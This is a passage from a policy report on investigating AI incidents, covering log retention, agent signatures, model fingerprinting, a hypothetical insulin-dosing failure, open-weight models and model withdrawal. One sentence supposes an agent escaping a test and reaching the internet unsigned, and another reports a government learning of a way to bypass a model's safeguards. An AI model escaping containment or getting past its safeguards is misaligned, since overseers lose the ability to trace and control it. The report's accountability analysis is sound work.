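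These logs are also the most intrusive evidence, because people tell AI systems about their health, money and families. Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in the report and giving investigators fuller ones on request. They found in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they broke its usage rules. Some business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements under which the developer normally stored nothing, which might make a full investigation impossible. A clinic has good reason to want such an agreement, but a missing log could also do the most damage there.

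The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Teichmann notes that this is in tension with data protection law and wants the two sets of regulators to issue joint guidance. Removing names does not fully solve the problem because people can sometimes be identified without them, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. One compromise would be to delete the conversation early but keep the time, the product, the model version and a hash (a short code computed from the text). If the patient still had a copy of the conversation, an investigator could compute its hash and check that it matched the stored one. The hash would be useless if nobody had kept an exact copy.

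When an agent acts on somebody else's website, the site's owner has no access to these logs and needs a visible identifier. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, launched in 2025, signs its web requests cryptographically. A website can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes and know which company to contact. Such signatures could have spared DseWiki's moderator months of uncertainty. An identifier for the company also reveals less about users than one that follows the same person from site to site. But an agent that escapes from a test may reach the internet by a route that adds no signature, and an unsigned request does not show who sent it.

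If there are no records, investigators can try fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, using as few as eight questions. That is accurate enough to help a regulator decide which developer to question next. But at a 5% error rate, a thousand complaints would produce about 50 wrong names, too many for public accusations. The method also requires access to the running product, and it identifies the model in use on the day of the test, which may have replaced the one that caused the harm.

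A good incident record should name the company hosting the model as well as the model itself, because the host can change how the model behaves. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared answers from 31 services hosting Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had released, and found measurable differences in 11 of them. A host may have compressed the model to save money.

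### An insulin dose at a clinic

Suppose a medical software firm fine-tunes a developer's model to recommend insulin doses and runs it on a cloud host's computers. An American clinic uses the product. On Monday 3 May 2027, the product fails to account for a patient's kidney disease, which often calls for a lower dose, and recommends too much insulin. A nurse injects the recommended dose, and the patient spends two nights in hospital with dangerously low blood sugar.

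| Company | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | The patient, the dose and the harm | Which model and version recommended the dose |
| Software firm | How it changed the model, the product's version and which clinics use it | That anyone was hurt |
| Host | When the request arrived and which customer's software handled it | What the request was for |
| Developer | How it trained the original model and who has a licence for it | That the incident happened, or how the firm changed the model |

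This example assumes that the product is a regulated medical device and that the clinic has the same reporting duties as a hospital. If the clinic learns of the injury the same day, it has until 17 May to tell the software firm. If it waits until then, the firm has until 16 June to tell the FDA. A host that deletes its logs after 30 days will delete them on 2 June, two weeks before the firm's deadline. Once the clinic reports the injury, the software firm should therefore also have to save its own logs and ask the host to do the same.

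The next step is to find out which company introduced the fault. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a copy of the original model so that investigators can compare it with the modified one. Suppose they give each version the same 2,000 invented patient records, all mentioning kidney disease, and count the dangerously high doses. The table shows two possible sets of results.

| Version tested | If fine-tuning caused the fault | If the original model had it |
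|---|---|---|
| Developer's original model | 3 | 88 |
| Software firm's version | 90 | 90 |
| Software firm's version with the clinic's settings | 91 | 91 |

If fine-tuning caused the fault, the software firm should warn every clinic that uses the product. The developer would still benefit from knowing, since other customers may be training its model on similar data. If the fault was in the original model, the developer should warn all its business customers, who should then warn their own users. The clinic's settings barely change the count in either set of results, so they are unlikely to be the cause.

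Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original can mislead when the original has a weakness that appears only after fine-tuning. If several firms' versions failed in the same way, the developer would have something to report even though its own model did not fail. Such a case would be hard to decide under Hacker and Holweg's general principle that the developer is not responsible for problems that arise solely from a customer's use.

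If the clinic were in the EU, the software firm would report to the national authority for medical devices, normally within 15 days, or within ten if a patient's health had unexpectedly and seriously deteriorated. The developer would have to tell the AI Office only if its model posed systemic risk and the developer knew the model was involved. Neither set of rules requires the software firm to tell the developer, so the developer's deadline might never start. Under California's SB 53, no one would have to report the incident.

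A rule like the one in EU food law could fill this gap. Each food business must be able to identify its suppliers and the businesses it supplies, but need not know the whole chain. Under a similar rule for AI, the clinic would tell the software firm about the injury, and the firm would tell the host and the developer. Warnings would travel back the same way. The developer would need to know the model version and the type of failure, but not the patient's name.

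The software firm should file the main report, because it is the only company with both the clinic's account of the harm and detailed knowledge of the product. The developer should file its own once it has reason to think that the fault affects other products. If the software firm does not report, a sensible fallback is to follow NHTSA's answer to Cummins and hold both companies liable until one of them reports.

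### The same fault in an open-weight model

Now suppose the developer released the model's weights. An anonymous person downloads them, fine-tunes the model and offers a free dosing tool through a messaging app. A patient follows the tool's advice and ends up in hospital.

The patient knows only the tool's name. The messaging company may have a phone number or internet address for the account behind it, but no record of which model it uses. The platform that distributed the weights may have recorded thousands of downloads without knowing which one led to this tool. The developer has no log of the conversation, and no hosting company has a business customer it could name.

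The anonymous person may legally be a manufacturer and have to report the injury, but probably won't. The patient or a doctor can report it to the FDA voluntarily. If the tool is still running, the FDA could try to identify the underlying model by fingerprinting it. Developers can prepare for this by training a secret response into a model before releasing it. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) found that such responses could survive further fine-tuning. A match would lead the FDA to the developer but not to the person who ran the tool. Publicly naming the developer could also suggest that it gave the advice.

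Once the developer knew of the failure, it could test its original model. If the original had the fault, the developer could post a warning on the download page, publish a corrected version and ask the platform to contact everyone who had registered to download the original. Some platforms collect an email address before they allow a download, but people who got the weights from somebody else's copy would not be on the list. If the fault came from the fine-tuning, only the messaging company could reach the tool's other users. A law could require it to send them a warning when a health authority asked, without making it responsible for the advice.

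### Withdrawing a model

A warning may not be enough if a model is dangerous. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make binding any promises the developer offers to reduce systemic risk. Although the measure is worded as a request, the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply.

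The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, but not for models. Withdrawal means stopping further supply, while recall means getting the system back or putting it out of use. The difference hardly matters for a hosted model, because a developer that stops serving it does both at once.

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using that model and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Perez's account draws on Anthropic's statements and on articles in *The New York Times* and Axios, which reported that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

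The government had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Anthropic trained a filter to block the method, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Maldonado adds in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that Mythos 5 returned to about 100 vetted American institutions.

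This was an export control, not a product recall, and the government never published the order or its legal basis. A carmaker facing a recall order can see the evidence, answer it and go to court. Maldonado wants similar protections for AI companies, including written notice, time to fix the problem and a right of appeal. She also points out that British lawmakers said hospitals were using Fable 5 when it went offline. A sudden shutdown can therefore create its own safety problem, and companies that built products on the model would need to know which version they could safely switch to. These protections would take time, however, and a regulator might reasonably shorten them if a model was attacking other companies' computers.

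Hosted models are the easy case, but even there the legal power to stop a system is patchy. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding requirements on stopping a system in only seven. He also had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 he retained. Cases involving AI agents or physical harm mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, while cases of economic or informational harm mostly lacked legal authority or an institution able to use it. These are judgements about what could have happened, so the proportions are rough.

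A developer can stop distributing a model but cannot disable the copies people have already downloaded. In 2024, Microsoft released a model called WizardLM 2 and quickly deleted it because staff had not tested it for toxic output. According to *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024), people had by then downloaded and shared the model, and its open-source licence gave Microsoft no right to withdraw their permission to use it.

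Gagnon and colleagues propose licences that would let a developer require users to install a newer version, forbid particular uses or stop using the model altogether. The developer would have to act in good faith, treat users alike and give them time to comply. Anyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on the notice too. This could work for a hospital or a software firm, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect. But Gagnon and colleagues concede that changing the licence files alone is unlikely to reach every user. The anonymous person with the insulin tool could also ignore the change. Maldonado concludes that any required evaluation of an open-weight model should take place before its developer publishes the weights.
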